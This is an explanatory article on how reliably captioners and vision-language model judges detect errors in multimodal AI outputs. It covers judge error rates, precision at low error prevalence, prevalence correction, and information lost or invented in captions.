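# How reliable captioners and model judges are at verifying errors in multimodal AI

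## How one model is used to check another's output

Vision-language models are AI systems that take images and text as input and produce text. They describe photographs, answer questions about charts and transcribe scanned documents, and their developers want to find their mistakes before users do. Suppose a tester gives one of these models a photograph of a dining room and asks how many chairs are in it, and the model answers "four". The tester then needs to know whether that answer is wrong. A person could check it in perhaps ten seconds, but automated searches for failures produce such answers in bulk. Checking a hundred thousand of them at that rate would take about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, so testers often give the job to another model.

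The *target model* is the model under test, and the *judge* is the model that decides whether the target's output is wrong, whatever inputs it uses. Counting chairs is a realistic test, since *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists counting among the simple visual tasks that people find effortless but vision-language models often get wrong. But the judge is usually a similar kind of model, so it can miscount too, and it may share some parts with the target.

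### The parts of a vision-language model

A vision-language model typically consists of a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) calls the joining mechanism the *connector* and says that most current models follow this template.

An *encoder* turns an image or a text into vectors, lists of numbers that later parts of the system use. An image encoder usually cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector. It then adjusts each vector using the others, so that the vector for a chair leg also carries information about the chair around it. The connector converts these vectors into a form that the language model accepts. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) traces this path through Qwen2.5-VL, a model from the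 Chinese company Alibaba, in which the converted image vectors enter the language model's input alongside the vectors for the words of the question. The language model then produces its answer one word or word fragment at a time.

In this design the language model never receives the pixels, so it can use only the visual information that the encoder preserves. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this point. If the encoder's vectors contain no information about a fifth chair half hidden behind the table, the language model can only guess whether it is there.

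Developers rarely build all three parts from scratch. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that combines an existing image encoder, SigLIP 2, with an existing language model, Qwen3. A small network between them compresses each two-by-two block of image features into a single vector. The team first trained only this connector, on about 67 billion tokens (the fragments into which models divide their input), and then trained all three parts together.

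CLIP is the best-known source of ready-made encoders. It has one encoder for images and another for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to predict which caption belongs to which image. Training pulls the vectors of a matching image and caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, so the closeness of an image vector to a text vector indicates how well the text fits the image.

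CLIP's image encoder is also the foundation of many large vision-language models, according to *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025). One of them is LLaVA-1.5, an open model that researchers have studied heavily (*Counting Circuits*, 2026). SigLIP 2 is a more recent pair of encoders in the style of CLIP. Its image encoder is used in Qwen3-VL and in *AMALIA-VL* (2026), a European Portuguese model from an unrelated team.

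Developers also use each other's language models. InternVL3.5 uses an image encoder from its own line but takes Qwen3 as its language model, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). The parts are interchangeable enough that Yang and colleagues built 210 working systems by pairing 70 image encoders with three language models.

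Two models belong to the same *model family* if they come from one line of development and so share architecture, training data or weights (the numbers that training sets). Models from different families can still share an encoder, so a model's name is a poor guide to what it shares with another model. Newer training methods have not removed the encoder. Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed sequences of text, images and video, but *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes a vision encoder that still converts the images before the rest of the model processes them.

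Checking can also involve a *captioner*, a model that turns an image into a text description, which another model may then read in place of the image. Some captioners are specialised systems, but any vision-language model becomes one when asked to describe a picture. The descriptions are selective. For example, *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) includes a sample caption for a picture of a fly that mentions the blurred background, the focus, the yellow flower under the fly and the colour green behind it, but not how many legs are visible.

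### Four ways to check an output

A language model that accepts only text can check an answer about a photograph if it is given a description of the image. In caption-based checking, a captioner writes that description, and the language model uses it, along with the question and the target model's answer, to return a verdict or a score. For example, the target model might answer "four" when asked how many chairs are in a photograph of a dining room. A caption that mentions five wooden chairs contradicts this answer, but one that mentions only "a table and some chairs" doesn't give the language model enough information to check it.

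*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) reviews GAVIE, a method that gives a language model detailed descriptions of an image and the coordinates of the objects in it. The language model then scores another model's response for accuracy and for relevance to the instruction. HRS-Bench, also covered in the survey, evaluates models that generate images. A captioner describes the generated image, and the score reflects how well that description matches the original request.

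A single verdict suits a short answer like "four" but is too coarse for a paragraph that makes several claims. If the target describes the room as having four wooden chairs around a round table with a vase on it, claim-by-claim checking splits the description into separate statements: there are four chairs, the chairs are wooden, the table is round, and a vase stands on the table. The input is the image with the target's text, and the output is a verdict on each claim, usually with a combined score.

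FaithScore, also in the survey by Chen and colleagues, uses a language model to split a description into claims. A visual entailment model, which tests whether an image supports a sentence, then scores each claim as one or zero, and the final score is a weighted combination of these values. In *OmniHallu* (2026), GPT-4.1 splits the text, specialised tools check the claims (for instance, an object detector looks for the objects mentioned), and another language model combines the evidence into a decision. Such methods show testers which part of a description is wrong, but they have more steps at which errors can occur.

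Similarity scoring dispenses with verdicts in words altogether. An image and a text go in, and one number comes out. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, pass the image through CLIP's image encoder to get a vector **v** and the text through its text encoder to get a vector **c**, and compute

score = 2.5 × max(cos(**c**, **v**), 0).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For real images and captions, Hessel and colleagues observed cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to about 0 to 1. The method needs no human-written reference caption. In the chairs case, the tester would turn the answer into a sentence such as "A photo depicts four chairs" and score it against the photograph. The method's main advantage is speed. Hessel and colleagues processed about 4,000 pairs a minute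 on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, the hundred thousand chair answers would take 25 minutes.

To turn the score into a decision, the tester must choose a threshold and flag every answer that scores below it. The formula doesn't specify this threshold. Raising it can catch more wrong answers but can also flag more correct ones.

The most direct method is to give a vision-language model the image, the question and the answer from the model being tested, and ask whether the answer is right. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) formally defines the judge as a function that takes an image, an instruction and a response and returns a score. Many judges also give a written justification. The judge may rate one output alone (*single-answer scoring*) or pick the better of two (*pairwise comparison*). A search for failures generally needs single-answer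 scoring because it has only one answer to check for each question.

Jain and colleagues use such a judge in a search for a target model's failures. One model writes questions about a photograph, the target answers them, and a vision-language judge called the "verifier" checks both. It first checks that the question is grammatical, self-contained and limited to one thing, that answering it requires the image, and that it has an unambiguous answer. "How many chairs would suit this room?" would fail the last test. The verifier then writes out its reasoning about the image and judges the target's answer. Without the check on questions, the search could count many flawed questions as failures by the target.

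### When a correct answer already exists

How much depends on the judge varies a great deal with the task. Wiles and colleagues searched for failures of image classifiers, which assign each picture a label from a fixed list. They asked an image generator for a realistic photograph of a fly, so they had the correct label before the classifier ran, and they could find errors by comparing two labels. Their captioner came in afterwards, to describe the pictures that the classifier had got wrong. A poor caption could spoil the explanation of a failure, but it could not change which labels matched. (The generator could still fail to draw a fly, of course.)

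Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, often come with an answer key that serves the same purpose. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a case similar to the chairs example. The small model SmolVLM2-500M was asked "How many wheels do you see?" and answered that two were visible, but the correct answer in the key was six. A checker with the key can mark this as a mismatch without looking at the picture.

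Matching an output against a key still requires judgment. The same paper includes the question "Are the boats seaworthy?", with the key "yes". Two models recognised the boats but did not give the expected answer. The automatic rule for sorting errors into types searched the output for the key's wording, did not find it, and classified the case as a failure to recognise the object.

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests models by altering the images and questions of existing benchmarks. It treats a mismatch with the answer key only as a candidate failure, because the tested model may have given a correct answer that the key omits, such as a synonym. The alteration may also have changed the right answer, for example by removing a chair from the photograph, or left an input that no longer makes sense.

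Their judge therefore works in two steps, with the original image, question and answer as a reference. It first checks, without access to the target's output, whether the altered input still has the original answer, and then checks whether the output is wrong. *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026) likewise supplies the correct answer to its judge, Gemini 3 Pro, which returns a score from 0 to 5, an error type and a reason. A judge given the correct answer can do much of its work by comparing texts, which is far easier than counting chairs in an image.

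Open-ended outputs have no answer key. Nobody has counted the chairs in a hundred thousand web photographs, and no key can cover everything a free description might mention. Chen and colleagues say that fewer benchmarks use open-ended outputs because errors in them are hard to detect. Some methods can partly replace a key. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) describes one such system, MultiMon, which relies on the fact that if two inputs with different meanings produce the same output, at least one output must be wrong. But in a search like that of Jain and colleagues, where a model makes up new questions as it goes, the list of failures is the list of answers the judge rejected, and this open-ended setting is the only one in which the results depend entirely on the judge.

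### Measuring a judge

To test a judge, a tester needs outputs that people have already checked. In an invented example, people check 1,000 answers about chairs and find that 100 are wrong. The judge flags 80 of the wrong answers and 45 of the 900 correct ones.

- *Recall* is the share of the target's real errors that the judge flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *miss rate* is the remaining 20%.
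- The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the judge wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are really wrong, here 80 out of 125, or 64%.

The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the 45 correct answers that the judge flagged by mistake. The false alarm rate is the share of all correct answers that the judge flagged, while precision is the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong. Recall is harder to measure than precision because people can measure precision by checking only the flagged answers, but to find the 20 errors that the judge missed, they must also check answers it accepted.

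Terminology varies between papers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the medical terms sensitivity and specificity, but treats a correct answer as the "positive" case. Its specificity is the probability that the judge recognises an incorrect answer, which is recall as defined above, and one minus its sensitivity is the false alarm rate. In one of its illustrations, a judge errs on 30% of incorrect answers and 10% of correct ones, which gives a recall of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

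These rates measure how often a judge errs, but not whether its errors coincide with the target's. If the 20 wrong answers that the judge accepted in the earlier example are a random selection, every common kind of mistake will probably still appear among the 80 it caught. But if all 20 involve a chair partly hidden behind a table, an entire kind of mistake may be missing from the list, and the tester can't tell this from the list alone. A class of inputs on which a model errs systematically is called a *blind spot*, and the judge and target may have the same ones.

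A judge that shares an image encoder with the target model may well miss the same errors, since a chair that is missing from the target's vectors may also be missing from the judge's. Common training data could have a similar effect. But checking a proposed answer is a different task from producing one, and the judge may be much larger or reason at greater length, so the overlap in their errors has to be measured. Jain and colleagues searched for failures in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL models with a larger Qwen3-VL model as the verifier, but scored the final results with Gemini 3 Flash, a model from outside that training process.

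## What a judge's error rates do to a large search for failures

The judge in the chairs example had a precision of 64%, but that figure depended on one answer in ten being wrong. A capable target model may err much less often on ordinary inputs, and then a much smaller share of the answers flagged by the same judge would be real errors.

### The same judge with rare and common errors

Suppose a search collects 100,000 outputs, of which 2,000 (2%) are wrong. A judge with 80% recall flags 1,600 of the errors and misses 400. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 correct outputs. The tester gets a list of 6,500 supposed failures, of which 1,600 are real, so precision is about 25%.

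Now suppose that 30% of the outputs are wrong. The judge flags 24,000 of the 30,000 errors and 3,500 of the 70,000 correct outputs, and precision is 87%. The judge is the same in both searches. But correct outputs outnumber errors by 49 to 1 in the first search and by only 7 to 3 in the second, so the false alarms swamp the real errors in one and barely matter in the other. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

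precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p)).

For this judge and 100,000 outputs, the formula gives:

| Outputs that are wrong | Real errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Precision | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 4,975 | 7% | 100 |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% | 400 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% | 2,000 |
| 30% | 24,000 | 3,500 | 87% | 6,000 |

When errors are rare, a lower false alarm rate improves precision far more than a higher recall does. In the search where 2% of outputs contain errors, a judge that caught every error but still flagged 5% of the correct outputs would have a precision of 29%. With the original recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6% for precision to reach 50%.

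A list with 25% precision is still useful. At ten seconds per item, a person could check all 6,500 flagged outputs in about 18 hours, compared with 280 hours for the full 100,000. The 400 missed errors are much harder to find. They are scattered among 93,500 accepted outputs, so a person would have to check more than 200 of those, on average, to find one.

Testers can also raise the share of errors among the outputs they send to the judge. Duan and colleagues, for example, send only outputs that don't match an answer key. With their main method, the judge confirmed 82% of 148,314 such candidates as failures, and human annotators agreed with 89% to 95% of a sample of the confirmed failures, depending on the task. They also agreed with at least 85% of a sample of 200 rejections. Testers without an answer key can't filter outputs this way.

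### Recovering the true error rate

The share of outputs the judge flags is a poor estimate of how often the target errs. In the 2% search, the judge flags 6.5% of the outputs, more than three times the true rate. In the 30% search, it flags 27.5%, slightly too low. The flagged share is right only when 20% of the outputs are wrong, because the judge's 4,000 missed errors and 4,000 false alarms then cancel out.

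Medical screening has the same problem, and Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave a correction for it. It uses *specificity*, the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, which is one minus the false alarm rate. The flagged share q consists of the errors that the judge catches and the correct outputs that it flags by mistake:

q = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

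Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

In the search with a 2% failure rate, q is 0.065, specificity is 0.95 and recall is 0.80. This gives p = (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02, which matches the true rate.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how much better than chance the judge is, and equals 1 for a perfect judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that J also determines how much of a real difference between two target models remains in their flagged shares. If one target errs on 2% of outputs and another on 4%, this judge flags 6.5% and 8%, so the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.5.

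J is zero for a judge that flags wrong and correct outputs at the same rate. Such a judge flags the same share of outputs whatever the target's error rate, p. Its verdicts therefore contain no information about p, and the formula fails because it divides by zero (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*).

The estimate becomes unreliable well before that point. For example, a weak judge with 30% recall and a 20% false alarm rate has a J of 0.1. In the 2% search it flags 20.2% of the outputs, and the formula returns the correct 2% if the tester has both rates exactly right. But if the tester believes the false alarm rate is 19%, the formula returns 11%, and if the tester believes it is 21%, the formula returns an impossible −9%. With the stronger judge, the same one-point mistakes give 3.3% and 0.7%, which are possible but still far from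 2%. Estimating how often rare errors occur therefore requires an accurate false alarm rate, even with a good judge.

Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

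*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies the same formula to language-model judges. The labelled outputs used to measure a judge's recall and specificity must resemble the ones in the search. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on two text models' answers to biology exam questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using one set of rates for both models can therefore reverse a comparison, and Fiedler reports a case in which the corrected estimate confidently favoured the less accurate model.

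The formula is also no help if nothing is flagged. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automatic quality check on a text system that takes food and drink orders. It failed none of 100 conversations in which human review had confirmed 23 defects. With q at zero, the formula returns zero or less for any judge better than chance. (The cause was partly mundane. A judge model often noted the defects, but the final check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.)

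### Random and systematic errors

The formula estimates the number of errors, but a tester also wants to know what kinds they are. How well the search shows this depends on how the judge's mistakes are distributed.

Suppose 300 of the 2,000 errors in the 2% search are miscounts of chairs partly hidden behind a table. If the judge misses errors at random, it catches about 240 of these, and the tester will easily notice the pattern. A larger search makes up for random misses because twice as many outputs will contain about twice as many of these miscounts.

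Suppose the judge catches only 10% of the hidden-chair errors and 92% of the other 1,700. It flags 30 hidden-chair errors and 1,564 others, so overall recall is still 80%. Hidden-chair errors are 15% of the target's errors but less than 2% of the real errors on the list, and less than 0.5% of the whole list once the 4,900 false alarms are included. A person who reads 200 items from the list should expect to see about one hidden-chair error, compared with about seven if the judge's misses were random. A single case looks like an accident, but hidden-chair errors account for 270 of the 406 errors the judge missed.

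Correcting with the judge's overall recall and specificity doesn't recover the error rate for the class either. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 questions involve hidden chairs, and the true error rate on them is 3%. The judge flags 30 of the 300 errors and, at a 5% false alarm rate, 485 correct answers, which together make up 5.15% of the class. The formula turns this into an error rate of 0.2%. Edwards and colleagues recommend using separate rates for each group when they differ, and with the class's actual recall of 10%, the formula does return 3%. But the tester would have to suspect the class before measuring recall on it, and the estimate would be very unstable because J within the class is only 0.05.

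Studies have found that text judges catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in text, the six best judges caught 36% to 72% of explicit linguistic errors but 19% to 31% of "cultural missingness" errors, which take more cultural knowledge to recognise. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on records of AI agents using software tools. A judge that judged only the outcome caught 34% of the cases in which an agent had used the wrong tool, while one that went through the steps caught all of them.

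Asking the same judge twice may not help. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that when vision-language models answered with clicks, a second call to the same model repeated 64% to 83% of its errors. These were errors in answering rather than judging, but checking an image requires much of the same visual work. Errors damage the list when they concentrate in one class, but a judge could also fail consistently on a scattered set of images, so a repeated error is not necessarily part of a blind spot.

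False alarms can concentrate in one subject too. Suppose the judge counts reflections as extra chairs and rejects 3,000 of the search's 5,000 correct answers about rooms with mirrors. It rejects only 1,900 of the other 93,000 correct outputs, so the overall false alarm rate is still 5%. A tester who groups the 6,500 flagged outputs by subject will find that nearly half involve mirrors, and may report mirrors as the target's greatest weakness. Yet the target counted the chairs correctly in all 3,000 of the rejected mirror answers.

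This mistake is easier to catch than a missed class because the evidence is on the list. Someone who looks at twenty of the mirror photographs will probably see what went wrong. Most of the evidence for the hidden chairs is among the outputs that the judge accepted.

### Why agreement with humans is not enough

Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers almost always report a judge's reliability as agreement with human ratings. *VRIQ* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, is a typical multimodal example. It used GPT-5.2 to judge whether 1,045 descriptions correctly identified what was in an image, and the model's judgments matched those of human annotators on 92.8% of them.

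In the 2% search, the judge correctly flags 1,600 errors and accepts 93,100 correct outputs, so it agrees with a perfect human checker 94.7% of the time. A judge that accepted every output would agree 98% of the time but find no errors.

The 98% figure also doesn't determine recall. It means that the judge made 2,000 mistakes among the 100,000 outputs. If all 2,000 are missed errors, recall is zero. If all 2,000 are false alarms, recall is 100% and precision is 50%.

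In a real example from Collot and colleagues, two judges checked 1,000 text responses for safety violations, and 83 of the responses were violations. The first judge missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses, while the second missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. The second agreed with the correct labels more often (90% against 85%), even though it missed nearly twice as many violations. Collot and colleagues prefer the average of recall and specificity, which favours the first judge and doesn't change with the frequency of violations. But a tester searching for failures with few people to review the flagged responses might reasonably choose the second judge, and needs both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate to make that choice.

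Many papers also report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for the amount expected by chance. The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of zero, as it should, but kappa also depends on how common errors are. The judge with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate has a kappa of 0.36 in the 2% search and 0.77 in the 30% search. *VRIQ* reports a kappa of 0.86 and 92.8% agreement, which together imply that roughly half the descriptions were failures, far more than in many searches.

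In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the text judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. It missed only 0.46% of the wrong answers but flagged 8.5% of the correct ones, often because they were hedged or incomplete. Nearly half the answers in this set were wrong, so precision was 91%. With the same two error rates, precision would be about 19% in the search with a 2% failure rate.

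### Two multimodal audits that measured both kinds of error

In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) searched for failures of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with yes/no questions generated from the annotations of existing photo collections. The questions came in pairs with opposite answers, for example whether a photograph contained exactly one toilet and whether it contained exactly six. They counted a pair as a failure if the model's answer to either question differed from the stored answer.

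One author checked 100 of these failures against the photographs. Only 45 were clear errors by the model, while 37 had wrong labels and 18 were ambiguous. A search for failures selects for wrong labels, because a correct answer counts as a failure whenever the label is wrong. Labels were wrong in 10 of the 20 colour pairs but only 5 of the 20 counting pairs.

Qi and Wang then used three vision-language models as judges: Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each answered the questions from the image, without seeing the stored answers or the target's answers. The researchers kept a failure only if the majority of judges agreed with the stored answers to both questions. This left 35 of the 100 audited failures, of which 30 were real, so precision was 86% and recall was 67%. In 12 of the 15 real errors that this rule discarded, the judges' majority contradicted a stored answer.

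These rates are rough because one person labeled the cases, the researchers had used the same 100 cases to calibrate the judges, and recall covers only errors that had already reached the list. The judges later kept 33% of 45,430 suspected failures. In the audit, they had rejected 50 of the 55 cases that were not clear errors, a specificity of 91%. With that specificity and the audit's recall, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimate that about 42% of the suspected failures were real errors, with a standard error of roughly 6 points.

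The false alarms made the model worse when Qi and Wang trained it on its supposed failures without checking them first. On a separate set of 747 question pairs with human labels, the original model got 87.4% right. Training on failures the judges approved raised this to 92.4%, but training on unchecked failures lowered it to 80.8%. The model trained on unchecked failures answered only 4% of negated questions about absent objects correctly, compared with 88% for the original.

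In the second audit, the judge caught nearly every failure but raised many false alarms. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave models blank or unrelated images and counted a failure when the model answered as if the image supported the question. Their main judge, GPT-5.5, read the question, the response and a caption of the image. Two people labelled 420 responses, and a third settled their disagreements. With these responses weighted to match the larger pool, the judge had 96% recall and 60% precision. The failure rate was 39% according to the judge and 25% according to the human labels.

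Those figures imply a false alarm rate of about 20%. When a quarter of the responses are failures, most of the flagged responses are real failures. At the same error rates, the search in which only 2% of responses are failures would flag about 1,900 real failures and raise about 20,000 false alarms, for a precision of 9%.

The false alarms were also concentrated on unrelated images, where people often decided that the model had acknowledged the problem or described the actual picture. The judge and the annotators agreed closely on blank images. This pattern reversed the comparison between the original model and one retrained version. Their failure rates were 39% and 22% by the human labels, but 45% and 51% by the judge's. Some of the disagreement arose because the judge's rule counted garbled responses as failures and the main human measure did not. Counting them as failures in the human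 labels too raised kappa from 0.63 to 0.84.

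## Checking an image through its caption

In Ahmed and colleagues' audit, the main judge, GPT-5.5, read a caption in place of each image. In this kind of check, only the captioner receives the image, and a language model gives the verdict based on the caption. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) uses the same arrangement to answer questions instead of judging answers. The captioner describes the image without access to the questions, so it can't tailor the description to them.

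Suppose a photograph shows a clock reading ten past two, and the captioner writes "a clock on a wall". The target model, asked for the time, answers "ten past two". The language model checking that answer cannot tell whether it is correct, and a more capable one couldn't either, because the caption doesn't give the time. If the language model accepts answers it cannot check, it misses every misread clock, but if it rejects them, it flags every correct reading.

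Suppose the captioner misreads the clock and writes "a clock on a wall showing ten to two". The language model will reject the correct answer, and its reasoning will look sound to anyone who hasn't seen the photograph. If the target misreads the clock in the same way, the language model will accept the wrong answer.

### When the captioner only describes the error

Early searches for failures used captions for an easier task. In the search by Wiles and colleagues, the image generator Imagen drew pictures from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and a standard classifier, ResNet-50, labelled them. The known label settled whether the classifier was wrong, so the captioner, Flamingo, only had to describe the misclassified pictures in a few short sentences.

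Wiles and colleagues then treated each description as a hypothesis about the cause of the error. To test it, they used Imagen to generate new images from the description and compared the classifier's failure rate on these with its rate on images from the plain prompt. They also tried each sentence of the description separately and dropped adjectives, which shortened one description to "it is on a flower". The classifier mistook 0.0014% of flies from the plain prompt for bees, but 0.72% of flies on flowers, a rate about 500 times as high. Putting crayfish in nets raised the rate at which it mistook them for chain-link fences from 0.00047% to 1.73%.

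The researchers also tested images from other sources to see whether the errors were specific to Imagen. The classifier labeled none of DALL·E 2's 30 images of plain flies as bees, but it mislabeled nine of the 30 showing flies on flowers. With photographs from Google Image Search, again 30 per query, the number labeled as bees rose from zero to two, and the number labeled as fences rose from zero to four.

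A larger test used 100 photographs per query for 36 other pairs of labels, and confusion rose in six pairs. For example, the classifier mistook 1.1% of robins for hummingbirds, but 10.3% of robins in flight. In the other 30 pairs, the classifier never made the error on photographs from either query. Wiles and colleagues suspect that they had too few photographs. That is plausible for the rare errors, but less so for white envelopes with a red dot, which the classifier had mistaken for ping-pong balls in 75% of the generated pictures. However, the image search may not have found many such envelopes.

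They also checked 2,000 generated pictures, ten for each of 200 labels, and found that 3.95% did not show the right object. In 1.45%, the object belonged to the wrong broader category. That rate is higher than the classifier's total failure rate on plain flies, 0.48%. So for objects that Imagen draws badly, some apparent failures of the classifier may be failures of the generator.

Flamingo's captions could miss the cause of an error. When the classifier mistook one crayfish for a chain-link fence, the caption mentioned the animal's orange colour, its two antennae and the direction it faced, but nothing that would explain the confusion, although Wiles and colleagues found the reason obvious from the picture. In their method, such a caption only leads to an unhelpful hypothesis. New images generated from it don't raise the failure rate, and the search moves on, but there is no such test when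 a caption is used as the evidence for a verdict.

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) had people judge whether a model's outputs were correct. A user of their tool, AdaVision, types a topic such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The target model processes the pictures, the user marks a few of its outputs as right or wrong, and the next round retrieves pictures similar to the failures. GPT-3 suggests further topics. One target model was the captioner OFA-Huge, which users tested for descriptions that would badly mislead a visually impaired person in a kitchen or a school. They found, for example, that it misidentified oven mitts.

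Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with Domino, an automatic method that groups a classifier's errors and captions each group. When OFA wrote the captions, a third were nonsensical or failed to mention the object in question, such as "three oranges and an apple on a white background" for errors on lemons. In a second version, which filled in templates, 62% of captions had these problems. The strongest classifier failed on only 7% to 9% of new pictures that matched the remaining captions, compared with 28% for the topics that AdaVision's users had found. The captions probably explain only part of this gap, since Domino had to work from the errors in one fixed test set while the users could search billions of pictures.

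### What captioners leave out

Captioners have improved much since then. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images, half of them film scenes with complicated social behaviour. They asked the recent models to describe what was happening in one sentence. If the sentence left out a relevant object, they asked follow-up questions to find out whether the model had overlooked it, misidentified it, or recognised it but not mentioned it. The newest models made almost none of these errors and rarely invented objects.

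But "relevant" here means relevant to the main event in the scene, and the models were prompted to leave out objects that didn't help to explain it. Under that instruction, a model should omit a wall clock behind two people arguing, even though a tester may want to ask what time it shows.

In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much information captions lose when the questions are this specific. They collected 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. Each captioner described the images without seeing the questions, and a text-only model, Qwen2.5 72B, answered from the descriptions. GPT-5 got about 98% right when it was given the images. Qwen2.5 scored about 9 points lower using GPT-5's captions.

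The 98% flatters GPT-5, which had helped to write and filter the questions. It does make the loss easier to interpret, though. GPT-5 could see nearly everything that the questions asked about, so most of the 9 points must have gone missing in its descriptions or in Qwen2.5's reading of them. The loss, in percentage points, depended heavily on the captioner and the kind of image:

| Captioner | Everyday photographs | Documents | Product pages | Robot and first-person scenes |
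|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored only 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17 points apart when Qwen2.5 answered from captions the two models wrote. A model's score on ordinary visual questions is therefore a poor predictor of how useful its captions are.

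Longer captions help up to a point. Very short captions, averaging 21 words, scored about 34 points lower than those prompted by "Describe this image in detail", which averaged 317 words. Asking for a very long caption raised the average length to 471 words but improved the score by less than half a point. When the captioner was given a list of aspects to cover, its captions scored lower than the very long ones in 23 of 25 question categories, because models tended to fill in the list like a form.

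*Read Before You Use* (2026) reports larger losses with smaller captioners. It replaced images with captions in 245 stored items whose images contained enough information to answer a question. Only 61% of the items still contained enough information with captions from GPT-4o mini, and 67% with captions from Qwen3-VL-4B. In one case, the captions didn't mention that dates on a whiteboard had been crossed out, which the question depended on. If a judge accepted every answer that such captions neither confirmed nor contradicted, it would miss most of the errors on a third or more of the questions.

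A language model can also answer without evidence. When Yang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 no caption, it chose the option "Cannot answer from the caption" 92.6% of the time and picked an answer in the other cases.

### What captioners invent

For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check about 104,000 descriptive sentences against their images. The share of sentences with an error ranged from 26.6% for ShareGPT, an older captioner, to 6.5% for the best. The paper gives the 6.5% figure for GPT-5 in one place and for Gemini 3 in another. For many captioners, the most common errors were in attributes, such as an object's colour or texture. Other errors were in the number of objects, their location, the direction they faced, or text in the image.

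These rates make long captions less attractive than the omission figures suggest. A 317-word caption has about 18 sentences at the average sentence length in HalDec-Bench, and with an error rate of 6.5%, about one of them would be wrong. Most such errors would be irrelevant to the tester's question, but a wrong chair count or clock time could reverse a verdict.

The language model that reads the caption has little basis for noticing errors in it. Saito and colleagues paired true and false sentences with unrelated images and measured the probability that Llama-4, a vision-language model, assigned to each sentence. On average, it assigned higher probabilities to the false ones. Captioners often err by describing what usually appears in similar scenes, so an invented detail is unlikely to sound odd.

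### Scene graphs in place of captions

A scene graph describes an image in a more structured form, as a set of objects with their attributes and relations. For the clock, it might record that there is a clock, that it is round and that it hangs on a wall. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a judge that compares the target's statements with such a graph. A language model first splits the statements into facts of the same form. The judge then computes the *graph edit distance*, the smallest total weight of the additions, deletions and substitutions that turn the target's graph into the image's graph.

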